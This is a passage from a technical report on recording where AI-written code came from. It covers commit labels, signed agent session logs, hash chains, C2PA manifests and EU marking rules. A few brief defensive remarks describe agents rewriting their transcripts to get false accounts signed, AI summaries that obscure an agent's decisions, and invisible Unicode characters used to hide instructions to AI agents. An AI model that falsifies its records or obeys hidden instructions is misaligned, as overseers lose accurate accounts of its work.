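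Some labels are also ambiguous. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for further evidence of AI use where the name of a branch (a separate line of work in a project) suggested a particular agent. It confirmed AI use in 95% of cases where the name began with `codex/`, but in only 42% where it began with `claude/`. Horikawa and colleagues recommend treating counts of explicit signatures as a lower bound on the work of coding agents.

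## Signed generation logs and reports of their use

The software that runs a coding agent can keep a record of the agent's work. The simplest record is a label like those that Horikawa and colleagues counted. A much stronger one is a log of the whole session with a signature that ties the log to the code. Such records don't depend on entropy, so they work as well for a one-line proof or a copied invoice as for a long program. But someone has to set up the recording before the model starts to write, because nobody can reconstruct the session from the finished file.

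### Labels in commit messages

When Claude Code commits a change in Git, the most widely used version-control system, it normally adds the line `Co-Authored-By: Claude` and an identifier for the model to the commit message. This line is easy to search for, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected 7,786,771 commits containing it, made by 185,517 authors in the tool's first 13 months. Other tools leave far fewer traces. Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with a distinctive Codex signature, about one for every thousand by Claude Code.

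The label is plain text, so a user can delete it or add it to their own work. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code lets users replace the label with any text, and that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets users and administrators turn it off. Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code, changed its default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases.

Some projects tell agents to leave out the label. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed the instruction files that agents read before they start work. Of the files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibited AI attribution and 3.5% required it. Labels can also be lost by accident when a maintainer squashes several commits into one, because the new message may not include the co-author lines (*Agents on the Patch Path*, 2026).

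It is hard to measure how often labels are missing, because unlabelled AI work looks like human work, but the rate can be estimated in a project whose code came entirely from agents. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a project, a Lean library of 126,367 lines that proves part of a major result in quantum complexity theory. Only 788 of the project's 2,778 commits (28.4%) carry any mark of an agent. In the early sessions, the agents committed under the default Git credentials of the computer they ran on. If agents labelled 28.4% of their commits in a project where they made half of all commits, 42% of the unlabelled commits would be theirs.

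Disclosure also looks low in scientific software. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, measured the share of commits with an AI attribution line between January and September 2026. The median was 0.57% in quantum-computing projects and 1.54% in other scientific Python projects. In a survey by the same researchers, 715 of 917 respondents said they used AI for quantum tasks. These figures don't show how often attribution lines are missing, because the respondents may not work on these projects and people can use AI without committing its code. The attribution lines may also reflect one person's settings more than a project's habits. In one project, a single contributor made 97% of the commits that had them.

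*Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no agent co-author lines in 23,065 commits by students in three successive years of a course, although some students mentioned AI tools in their project descriptions. Labels of human authorship aren't reliable either. According to *AgenTag* (2026), at least 5% of the pull requests marked as human in a widely used dataset mention an agent's help in their text.

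### Agent Trace

A commit label covers the whole commit, even if the agent wrote only one function and a person wrote the rest. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from January, records the origin of individual lines. Each record lists a file, one or more line ranges, and usually a contributor type: human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also include the model, a link to the conversation and a hash of the lines.

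A reader who wants to know where line 50 of a file came from uses Git's `blame` command, which shows the commit that last changed the line. The reader then looks up the trace for that commit and finds the range that contains the line. If a formatter has changed the line since the agent wrote it, `blame` shows the formatter's commit instead. Rebasing, which replays commits on top of a newer version of the project, causes a similar problem because Git gives the replayed commits new identifiers. Cursor leaves the handling of rebases to the developers who implement the specification. The optional hash helps find lines that have moved, but only if their text hasn't changed.

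Agent Trace also leaves open where to store the records, and it has no field for a signature, so anyone who can edit a record can change `ai` to `human`. The smallest valid record contains a file, a range of lines, a time and a few identifiers, but no model or commit. In April 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks reported early interest from software teams and gave the specification a cautious rating, recommending that readers assess it (*Agent Trace*, 2026).

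### Sessions, hashes and signatures

A signature makes changes to a record detectable. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Software around the agent records the session, including the prompts, the model's replies and every tool call with its result.
2. When the agent finishes, the software computes a hash of the file and another of the session log.
3. The software signs a statement that contains both hashes, the name of the model and the time.
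4. It publishes the statement, or only a hash of it, in a transparency log. This is a public list to which people can add entries but from which nobody can remove them unnoticed.
5. Someone who later receives the file computes its hash, finds the matching statement, and checks the signature and the log entry. To learn about the session, they also need the session log, whose hash they can check against the statement.

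The signed statement could look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "subject": {"file": "limits.py", "sha256": "5d0c81..."},
  "predicateType": "code-generation",
  "predicate": {
    "model": "example-model-4",
    "sessionLog": {"sha256": "a94e27..."},
    "finished": "2026-11-12T09:14:00Z"
  }
}
```

The transparency log guards against a dishonest signer, who could otherwise write a new statement next year and give it this year's date. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that a statement is among a million entries, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree, and a verifier uses them to recompute the root. Anyone who kept an earlier root can also check that the operator has only added entries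 since. People have to compare the roots they receive, or the operator could show different logs to different people.

Three open projects supply most of the parts. The first, in-toto, provides signed records of the steps in making a piece of software, so a recipient can check that the expected steps took place. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) explains that in-toto later gained a general format for statements. Each statement has a subject (the file or commit in question), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself). The example above is a simplified statement in this format.

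SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses this format to describe how source code became a finished program. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what a build record contains: the system that built the program, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components it used. SLSA also defines levels of protection for the build process. Its build records start from existing source code, so they don't show whether a person or a model wrote it.

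*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how Sigstore makes signing easier. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and a service called Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate, so the publisher doesn't have to protect a private key for years. The publisher then signs the file, and a transparency log called Rekor records the signature. The log shows who signed a file, but not which website or registry later distributed it.

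Developers could use these tools to sign a statement that certain agent sessions produced a certain commit, but Kainan and Hershman point out that in-toto has no ready-made predicate for this.

### When a formatter changes one space

Suppose an agent writes this file, and the software signs a statement containing its hash:

```python
def all_below(nums,limit):
    return all(x < limit for x in nums)
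```

If a signed statement identifies a generated file by its SHA-256 hash and a formatter then adds a missing space after a comma, about half of the hash's 256 bits change. The signature is still valid, but the statement applies to the earlier file, so someone who has only the new version will find no statement for it.

One solution is to treat the formatter as another step. The software that runs the formatter signs a second statement, with the hash of the original file (A) as the input and the hash of the new file (B) as the output. A verifier can then start from B, find A in the second statement, and follow A back to the session. If the original file still exists, the verifier can run the same version of the formatter on it and confirm the result without trusting the second signature.

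This also works for a person's edits, but everyone who changes the file has to sign a statement, and one missing statement breaks the chain. Agent Trace records can list a formatter among the tools that processed the code, but a verifier can't follow the change without hashes of the code from before and after formatting.

The other solution is to hash a canonical form. If $f$ is the file and $C$ is a function that puts code into a standard layout, the software signs

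$$h = H(C(f))$$

where $H$ is the hash function. Both versions of `all_below` have the same canonical form and therefore the same value of $h$. The signer and the verifier have to use the same version of $C$ with the same settings, and $C$ must not change its own output when someone runs it a second time.

A canonical hash still matches after a change in layout, but not after a variable is renamed. It also protects less of the file, since anyone can change whatever $C$ discards. If $C$ removed comments, for example, someone could add a false licence notice to a signed program and the hash would still match. In Python, $C$ has to preserve the indentation structure, which determines which lines belong to a loop.

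In *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, Santos (2026) converts JSON records of AI-assisted programming to the canonical form from RFC 8785 before hashing them. Two programs might still write the same record differently, and Santos had not yet tested difficult cases, such as unusual numbers, against the standard's examples.

Canonical hashes suit data files, whose layout usually has no meaning. For source code, recording each step works better, because formatting is rarely the only change. A statement can also contain both the ordinary and canonical hashes, which lets a verifier tell an untouched file from a reformatted one.

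Neither solution helps when a person independently writes the same code as the agent, and searches of stored outputs have the same problem. Signing a statement about a commit avoids most of this ambiguity, because the commit's hash also covers the rest of the project, the author, the time and the preceding history.

### Agentic process evidence

Kainan and Hershman proposed a format for such statements in October 2026. Both work for JFrog, which sells registries for storing and distributing software packages, and their design relies on such a registry to hold the logs.

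A commit can result from several sessions, for instance when an agent delegates part of the work to other agents or a developer continues the next day. The proposed statement therefore has one commit as its subject and lists every session that affected it, with the location and SHA-256 hash of each log. In the paper's example, three sessions produced a commit that limits how many requests an online ordering service accepts.

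The statement must also include the software that ran the agent, its version, the start and end times, and an accountable person. Reviewers, tools, the guidelines the agent read and the model are optional, so a valid statement may not show which model wrote the code. When a log includes the model, it can list both the name the user requested and the exact version used.

The recording software can receive events from the agent program, read the program's transcript, or sit between the agent and the services it calls. Each method captures only what passes through it. Kainan and Hershman want the logs and the signing key kept out of the agent's reach, because an agent that could rewrite its transcript could get a false account signed.

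Before a company merges or releases the code, a separate program checks that an authorised key signed the statement, that the statement refers to the right commit, and that every log still matches its hash. If the statement is missing, the program blocks the release. It must report the missing statement as a failure, because GitHub treats a required check that reports "skipped" as passed.

Rebasing and squashing would break the link to the commit, so the proposal is to sign the logs only once the final commit is on the project's main branch. Until then, the logs depend on the security of the system that stores them. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but don't report using them. Birkholz and Heldt's February 2026 draft, *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*, similarly combines file attribution with the session record.

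### Incomplete and rewritten records

Little has been published about the use of signed session logs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works related to agent records and found few reports of protection against tampering. Several smaller studies have tried parts of the procedure, but none took real coding sessions through all five steps.

The first difficulty is getting people to keep complete records. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied a university course in which 18 pairs of students built applications with coding agents. The students had to save every session and label every commit with the agent and the specification it followed. Three pairs saved no sessions, and four saved only one. In the median project, 69% of commits had both labels.

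Of the 795 commits attributed to agents, 48% were made within two hours of a saved session. This only roughly measures how complete the records were, because a commit can come soon after an unrelated session or long after the one that produced it.

One team also falsified its records. The course required students to write a specification before the code, and this team had written none. On 6 October 2026, a student asked the agent to create specifications that appeared to date from the first day of the project. The team then replaced the project's history of 39 commits with one of 75, 22 of which added specifications. Three of those 22 were dated before the repository existed, and 13 had times ending in zero seconds, which happens by chance in about one in 60 commits.

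Pinto and colleagues discovered the change because GitHub keeps its own log of such replacements and still had the original commits. They conclude that rules of this kind need a source of truth outside the repository. A transparency log would be one such source. The team could have written any date into its commits, but the log would have had no entry for the specifications before 6 October.

### Linking sessions to each other

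Even when every session has a log, it may be unclear which sessions contributed to a file. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examines this problem with a prototype at Intel. The study used 45 real sessions, recorded between April and October 2026, in which one developer worked with the Copilot agent in Visual Studio Code.

One simple rule treats two sessions as connected if the second starts within ten minutes of the end of the first. The researchers checked this rule against cases where a session read a file that an earlier session had been the last to change. They found 24 such pairs. The ten-minute rule flagged seven pairs and was right about six, so it missed 18 of the 24. The median gap between writing a file and reading it in another session was 8.8 days.

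Timestamps alone would therefore miss most of the sessions behind a piece of code, at least for a developer who works this way. The comparison has a weakness, because the prototype identified files by location rather than by a hash of their contents. It could have connected two sessions by mistake if someone had overwritten a file outside the recorded sessions.

The logs also need to distinguish attempted edits from successful ones. Of 3,548 requests to change files, 40 (1.1%) never succeeded. A system that recorded only the requests would credit the agent with changes it never made.

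Soei stores events in a hash chain. The hash of each event $e_i$ also covers the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where $\|$ means that the software joins the two values together. Changing one event therefore changes every later hash. When the researchers altered an event in the middle of the chain, the prototype detected it. The chain of 42,398 events took up 15.2 megabytes, a fifth of the size of the raw transcripts, and a laptop checked it in about a third of a second.

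A hash chain by itself doesn't protect against the owner of the computer, who can change an event and recompute all the hashes that follow. To make such a change detectable, someone else has to hold a copy of a later hash, or the owner has to publish it. Khan and Kumar K S plan to add signed statements that link commits to sessions, but the prototype doesn't have them yet.

### Summaries that hide decisions

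Raw logs are long, and reviewers may prefer a summary. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes an Idaho National Laboratory project that follows quality rules from the nuclear industry, which require documented procedures and a review by someone other than the author. The team used Claude Code and Codex to add two test cases to TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion reactor.

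The researchers kept the agents' raw session files and linked them to the code changes. They also had AI write readable summaries, but these "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making". A signature on such a summary would only prove that nobody had changed it since it was signed. The researchers suggest instructing the agent to preserve important prompts and decisions, although agents in this project sometimes overlooked written instructions during long sessions.

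Bhave and colleagues therefore recommend saving the logs with a pre-commit hook, a small program that Git runs before every commit. The hook can copy the session file into the project even if the agent fails to. This still relies on the developer's cooperation, since Git lets users skip these hooks.

Session files can take up a lot of space, and the second test case alone took about 70 commits. The researchers propose keeping full logs of recent work and simplified or compressed versions of older logs. A simplified log would no longer match a hash signed earlier. Lossless compression would avoid this problem because unpacking the file restores the original bytes.

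### False records on a blockchain

Santos tested the publishing step with a blockchain, a shared list of transactions that no single party can easily rewrite. The system stores each prompt and code change on a public file network and puts only a hash and a reference on the blockchain. The trial covered 14 entries on a test network and 50 artificial ones on a local simulator. Santos estimates that 10,000 entries would cost $18 to $35 in fees.

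An outsider can use the entries to check whether anyone has changed, reordered or deleted a record since its publication. The entries also show that the record existed by a certain time and which key submitted it. They can't show that the prompt was genuine or that the program passed its tests, because the operator could have made up the whole record before submitting it. Santos suggests closing this gap by signing each event when the software captures it.

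Any transparency log has the same gap, so the blockchain doesn't make the contents more trustworthy. When a timestamp is enough, Santos recommends Rekor or OpenTimestamps, a free service based on Bitcoin, because both are cheaper and more mature.

### What a signature leaves open

A signature and a log entry together show which key holder approved which bytes, and by what date. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating such statements as proof that software meets its requirements, that a person authorised it or that it is safe.

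A signature also doesn't show that the record is complete. Suppose a developer asks a browser-based chatbot for a function and pastes the answer into the editor. The recording software records only that the developer inserted text, and may attribute the code to a person. The opposite mistake can happen when a developer pastes their own function into a prompt and the agent writes it to a file unchanged. The log then shows the model producing code that a person wrote. A complete log would reveal this, because the function also appears in the prompt, but a statement with only the file's hash and the model's name would not.

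Code without a signature may still come from a model. Even in the course where students had to keep records, many agent commits had no saved session nearby. A missing signature helps show where code came from only if a system blocks unsigned AI code and people can't easily get around it. Such a system would still have to recognise AI code that someone submits as their own.

### Privacy

The prompts and tool results that make a session log useful can also contain confidential information. Khan and Kumar K S studied 45 sessions and found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records from 16 of them. Five different access tokens accounted for 208 of the clearest matches. The agents had often repeated these secrets in their messages or used them in commands.

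Soei removes the contents of prompts, messages and commands before it stores anything, and a search of the log found no secrets. But a programmer can't use this log to find out which prompt produced a function. A company that needs this information has to keep the full log and control who can read it.

Publishing only a hash of a log hides its contents well if the log is long and varied, but outsiders can guess a predictable record, as they could with a provider's searchable store. If the only unknown in a customer's record is a refund of up to 1,000 dollars, an ordinary computer can hash all 100,000 possible amounts in less than a second and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the record before hashing prevents this, as long as the value stays secret.

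Deleting records also conflicts with using a transparency log, which is supposed to be permanent. A company that publishes only hashes can later delete the session log and keep the signed statement, as Kainan and Hershman suggest. Verifiers can then see which sessions and tools the statement lists, but they can't check what happened in those sessions. The system that Santos tested publishes the full contents permanently, so Santos considers a scan for secrets essential before real use, although the trial version didn't include one.

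### Who holds the keys

The value of a signature depends on who could have made it. If developers hold the keys, they can sign false statements about their own work, and an agent running under a developer's account may be able to sign in the developer's name. Sigstore's temporary certificates make stolen keys less useful, but they don't show whether a person or an agent was using the account.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents separate identities, while 45.6% run agents on shared access keys. When several agents share an identity, the signature can't show which of them did the work. In Santos's trial, one key could both add records and decide who else could add them, which Santos calls the weakest part of the system. A safer version would require several people to approve permission changes and would keep the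 signing key in protected hardware.

A company can hold the key on a central server that neither its developers nor their agents control. This protects the company against false records by its staff, but a customer or a court still has to trust the company. Otsuka and colleagues note that even a certificate that identifies a running program doesn't guarantee what the program will do.

The name of the model is especially hard to check from outside. Recording software on a developer's computer can usually log only the name that the online service reports. The provider knows which model ran and could sign a hash of each response, but it doesn't see how the developer's tools turn the response into a file. To cover both the model and the file, the provider would need to sign the response and the recording software would need to sign the finished file. With an open-weight model on a private computer,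 the same person controls the model, the log and the key, so the signature adds little to that person's word.

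## The C2PA standard for text and code, and analyses of its security

A signed session log usually stays in a company's registry, so someone who receives only the code has to know where to find the log. The C2PA standard puts the signed record, or a link to it, in the file itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a non-profit under the Linux Foundation, designed the standard mainly for photos, video and audio. Version 2.3 extended it to plain text in December 2025. Developers who have implemented version 2.4, released in April 2026, report that it also covers source code and web pages.

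### What a manifest contains

According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, software that signs a file first writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which program created it. The software then writes a claim that refers to each assertion and includes its hash, and signs the claim, so a single signature protects all the assertions.

A simplified manifest for a Python file could look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes. Real manifests use a binary format.

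```json
{
  "assertions": {
    "c2pa.actions": {
      "action": "c2pa.created",
      "digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia",
      "softwareAgent": "example-model-4"
    },
    "c2pa.hash.data": {
      "alg": "sha256",
      "hash": "91be07...",
      "exclusions": [{"start": 0, "length": 87}]
    }
  },
  "claim": {
    "generator": "example-agent 2.1",
    "assertionHashes": ["c40d1a...", "77f2e9..."]
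  },
  "signature": "b83c55..."
}
```

The value `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` means that a generative model made the content. A similar value, `trainedAlgorithmicData`, exists for data.

The second assertion contains a hash that ties the manifest to one file. This hash can't cover every byte, because the manifest is usually part of the file and adding it would change the hash. The software therefore leaves some bytes out of the calculation and lists them under `exclusions`.

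A validator checks the signature and recomputes the hashes. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes two positive results. "Valid" means that nobody has tampered with the manifest or the content since signing. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on the C2PA Trust List, which covers certificates for hardware and software. A trusted manifest therefore shows which product signed the file, but not who was using the product.

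When a C2PA-compatible program edits a signed file, it adds a new manifest that refers to the old one. Only the newest manifest has to match the current file, while the older ones record the file's history.

### Three ways to attach a manifest to text

| Method | Location of the manifest or link | Typical files |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | After the last visible character | Plain text, short passages for copying |
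| Visible block | In a comment, or in the settings at the top of a document | Source code, configuration files, Markdown |
| HTML element | In the page's `<head>` | Web pages |

The official text of version 2.3 contains only the method with invisible characters. Encypher sells signing services and describes itself as an author of the C2PA rules for text. In the documentation for its free software library, it lists all three methods as part of version 2.4. A second library, writerslogic's *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1*, also implements the visible block and attributes it to the C2PA specification.

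According to Encypher, a web page can either embed its manifest in a `<script type="application/c2pa">` element or link to it with `<link rel="c2pa-manifest">`. Encypher prefers the link. A page with more than one manifest fails validation.

### A signed Python file

With the visible block, a short signed program looks like this:

```python
# -----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- https://example.com/m.c2pa -----END C2PA MANIFEST-----
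def all_below(nums,limit):
    return all(x < limit for x in nums)
```

Python ignores the first line because it is a comment. The line only links to the manifest, so the server hosting the manifest has to stay online for as long as anyone might want to check the file. The code of *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.0* shows that the comment can instead hold the entire manifest as base64, an encoding that uses ordinary letters and digits. A 10,000-byte manifest would make the comment more than 13,000 characters long.

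Suppose the exclusion covers the first line and its line break, 87 bytes in total. The hash then covers the remaining 67 bytes, which are the function.

If a formatter adds the missing space after the comma, the text no longer matches the hash, and a validator reports that the content has changed. The same edit broke the match for the signed statement in the previous section. Git can also cause this problem if it converts line endings for Windows, which adds a byte to every line. Version 2.3 requires software to convert plain text to a standard Unicode form before hashing, which removes differences in how programs store accented letters but not differences in spacing or line endings. A formatter with its own signing key could avoid the mismatch by adding a new manifest.

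If a programmer copies a function without the comment that links to its manifest, the copy loses the manifest. If the programmer copies the comment too and pastes both into a larger file, the link still works, but the hash doesn't match the new file. In both cases, a validator can't confirm where the function came from, even though the function itself is unchanged.

A merge causes trouble even when the code doesn't conflict. Suppose two programmers start from the same signed file, and each has an agent change a different function. Both agents sign their versions and link to new manifests. Git can combine the two functions automatically, but it reports a conflict in the first line because both versions changed the link there. Keeping one link doesn't help, since neither manifest has the right hash for the combined file, and according to Encypher, keeping both is a validation error. Someone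 has to sign the merged file again, with a manifest that refers to both earlier ones.

C2PA's method works best for a file that nobody will edit again, such as a released script. In a project with frequent changes, every edit would need a new signature, and parallel edits would repeatedly conflict on the same line. Signing a statement about each commit avoids these conflicts because the statement isn't part of the file.

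The visible block also suits formal proofs. Lean marks comments with `--`, as SQL and Haskell do, so a proof file could contain the block as a comment without affecting what Lean checks.

### Invisible characters

Plain text has no comment syntax, so version 2.3 hides the manifest in Unicode variation selectors. A variation selector normally selects a variant of the appearance of the character before it. There are 256 selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so each can represent one byte of the manifest.

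Software adds the manifest to the end of the text in this order:

1. An invisible character, U+FEFF, marks the start.
2. Thirteen selectors encode a header, which consists of an identifier, a version number and the manifest's length.
3. One selector follows for each byte of the manifest.

In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text files, 16 of the selectors take three bytes each and the other 240 take four. If all byte values are equally common, the average is

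$$\frac{16 \times 3 + 240 \times 4}{256} \approx 3.94$$

A 10,000-byte manifest therefore adds about 39,400 bytes, including the header. That is almost 600 times the size of the 67-byte function above.

The manifest survives copying and pasting if the user selects the text to the very end. Someone who copies only the last paragraph also gets the manifest, but its hash won't match the copied text. The method is less suitable for source code, because Python reports a syntax error if the manifest's characters follow the last line of a program outside a comment.

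Constable and Hadley (2026) object to the method in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode standard. They note that the characters are valid but that C2PA uses them in a way that breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. They acknowledge that putting the manifest at the end is unlikely to interfere with searching or displaying the text. The committee had earlier discussed a proposal for two control characters that would label AI text, and generally agreed that such labels belong in a richer format than plain text.

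Attackers can use the same characters to hide code or instructions to an AI agent, so a cautious scanner may reject any file with a long run of them. The scanner could exempt runs that start with C2PA's identifier, but an attacker could copy the identifier. The scanner would therefore have to validate the whole manifest, and even a valid manifest can contain arbitrary data in custom assertions.

IETF's *Content Binding* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, avoids these problems by putting the data in a visible block below the text. The data is encoded in base64 between lines containing `BEGIN CONTENT BINDING` and `END CONTENT BINDING`. Readers can delete the block, and scanners don't need a special rule for invisible characters.

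### JSON and tables

JSON has no comments, and writerslogic does not list it as a supported format. Encoding the manifest as invisible characters causes other problems. After the closing brace, they make the record invalid, because JSON allows only ordinary spaces, tabs and line breaks there. Inside a value, they become part of the data, so a program that looks for the category `"billing"` would not find it if 10,000 invisible characters followed the final letter. Many programs also write such characters as escape codes, which would expand the 10,000-byte manifest to about 116,000 bytes.

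A developer could add a separate field for the manifest, but a strict schema would reject it. For formats that can't contain a manifest, C2PA recommends storing it in a manifest repository, a searchable collection of manifests. Someone with the record could compute its hash and use that to look up the manifest. The lookup fails if another program has changed the record's spacing, unless both sides convert the record to a canonical form before hashing it.

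The specification also allows one manifest to list the hashes of several files, which could suit a folder of JSON records. A receiver with only one of the records would need a separate copy of the manifest.

Tables in Excel's current format are easier to sign. An Excel file is a ZIP archive, and the manifest is an extra file inside it. Its hashes cover every other file in the archive and the archive's table of contents, so nobody can add a worksheet unnoticed. The manifest is lost if someone exports the table to CSV, a plain-text format.

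### Conflicting validators and unprotected bytes

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed the specification, several validators and the programme that certifies C2PA products. They found that certified validators can disagree about the same file and that attackers can change some parts of a file unnoticed. The examples in their summary are all images, but several of the weaknesses concern signatures and certificates, which work the same way for text.

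If a signing key is stolen or misused, the certificate's owner can revoke the certificate, but validators have to check for the revocation. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another certified validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

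C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy, since an online check reveals which certificate someone is looking up. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that validators should always check, and that downloadable lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better. If someone stole a coding agent's key and used it to sign malicious files, some validators could likewise keep accepting them after the company had revoked the certificate.

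Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone excludes a photo's GPS location from the hash, which the standard allows so that people can remove private details later. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a signed photo from the phone, and a certified validator displayed the false location without detecting the change.

Someone could likewise put working code among the 87 excluded bytes of a signed Python file. The hash wouldn't change, so the validator has to check that these bytes contain only the comment with the manifest. Version 2.3 has a similar rule for manifests hidden in invisible characters, requiring the excluded range to match the manifest exactly.

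The hash doesn't protect the link in the comment either. An attacker could replace the link with one to another manifest, but that manifest would need a valid signature and the correct hash of the function. So the attacker could change who vouches for the code and what they say about it, but not the code itself.

Text also creates a new way for validators to disagree, because one passage of version 2.3 describes how to choose the right manifest when a text contains several, while another defines an error code for the same case. One validator could therefore accept a text that another rejects.

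Timestamps are another weak point. A timestamp service can confirm when a signature existed, but the signed data does not refer to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. If the service is honest, the new timestamp can only be later than the original. A later timestamp could still matter in a dispute over which of two programmers wrote a function first.

Some signatures also fail validation as they age. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. According to the specification, validators can check a signature indefinitely if it has a trusted timestamp. These timestamps are optional, but a project that signs its source code would need them because code often stays in use for many years.

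Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 in detail and report that C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3. They found that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. They consider C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence.

### Manifests that contradict watermarks

A manifest can mislead even when the cryptography works. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues generated 500 images with an AI model and added an invisible watermark that identified them as synthetic. They then signed the images with a manifest that described them as edited in a photo program and left out `digitalSourceType`. The specification allows this omission. The manifests passed their check, and the watermark detector still identified the images as AI-generated.

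A validator that checks only the manifest cannot detect the contradiction, so Nemecek and colleagues proposed checking the manifest and the watermark together. Their procedure correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including compressed and cropped versions and simulated screenshots.

They signed the images with a certificate they had made themselves. In C2PA's terms, the manifests were valid but not trusted, and a validator that required the Trust List would not have accepted the signer. The Nikon case shows that someone can also get a commercial camera to sign an AI-generated image.

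A manifest can omit the statement about AI just as easily for code as for images, but it is much harder to detect that the manifest contradicts a watermark. The image watermark has 256 bits, and the detector requires at least 75% to match. If the bits read from an unmarked image are random, the chance of a false alarm is less than one in a trillion. The code watermarks in earlier sections often missed many programs at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, one in a hundred accurate manifests for human-written code would appear to contradict a watermark. A one-line proof or a copied invoice would usually carry no watermark to contradict a false manifest.

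### C2PA's position

C2PA doesn't guarantee that a manifest is true. Under its guiding principles, the specification should let people check whether assertions are well formed, belong to the file and are free from tampering, but should not be used to judge whether the provenance data is good or bad. The standard is therefore not meant to prevent misleading manifests of the kind that Nemecek and colleagues made. C2PA also states that the standard does not protect against the complete removal of a manifest.

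C2PA (2025) also separates the specification from the products that use it. The specification sets requirements for file formats, signing software and validators, but companies decide how to implement them. This is a fair response to criticism of validator bugs, but not to criticism of optional revocation checks or replaceable timestamps, since those come from the specification.

Certification is meant to reduce the differences between products. C2PA describes it as an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly and meets minimum security requirements. Golaszewski and colleagues dispute this, because certification relies largely on companies' reports about their own products and involves no examination of how they work or of their source code.

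C2PA's broader defence is that no single technique is enough. In its July 2026 guidance, it recommends combining manifests with watermarks and fingerprints (values computed from the content). If someone strips the manifest from an image, the watermark or fingerprint can help find the manifest in a repository.

This is a stronger argument for images than for short programs, whose winnowing fingerprints can match files by many different authors. For long and distinctive files, a fingerprint could recover a lost manifest even after the file has been reformatted or lightly edited. The recovered manifest would show where a similar earlier file came from, but its hash wouldn't match the new file.

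### Use for text and code

By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed certification, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. These figures don't show how many of the products can sign text. C2PA's guidance lists image, video and audio formats, PDFs and Office files, but not source code. It gives LinkedIn, YouTube and a US military media site as examples of services that display manifests, and mentions no code editor, coding agent or code host.

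Developers can use either library to add manifests to source files, but the libraries' existence is not evidence that projects do so. Encypher offers its library in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go, while writerslogic's is a small Rust package at an early stage.

Software publishers can already document origin without C2PA, as Encypher does for its own C2PA library. Version 2.1.0 of the library on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, comes with an in-toto statement and an entry in Sigstore's transparency log. These identify the source repository, the commit and the automated process that published the package. PyPI provides the statement alongside the package, so the source files need no extra comment or invisible characters.

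## What the law requires and what providers mark

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, now requires providers of generative AI in the EU to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce. Software must be able to read the marks, and people must be able to check whether an output is AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible.

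The duty covers only the first of the four questions about origin, whether an AI system was involved. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers don't have to keep a history of the content and shouldn't process information about its creator in order to mark it. A provider can therefore comply with a mark that reveals nothing about the session, the prompts or later edits.

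The rules take effect in stages:

- **2 August 2026:** Article 50 began to apply. Systems launched from this date on must mark their output from the start. Output from before this date doesn't need a mark.
- **2 December 2026:** The transitional period ended for systems that were already on the market before August.
- **2 February 2027:** Providers that have signed the EU's code of practice must make their watermark detectors interoperable.

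Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### From the first draft to the final code

The code of practice turns Article 50 into technical measures. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the law. Independent experts wrote it in three rounds, and the changes between rounds suggest what they thought providers could do.

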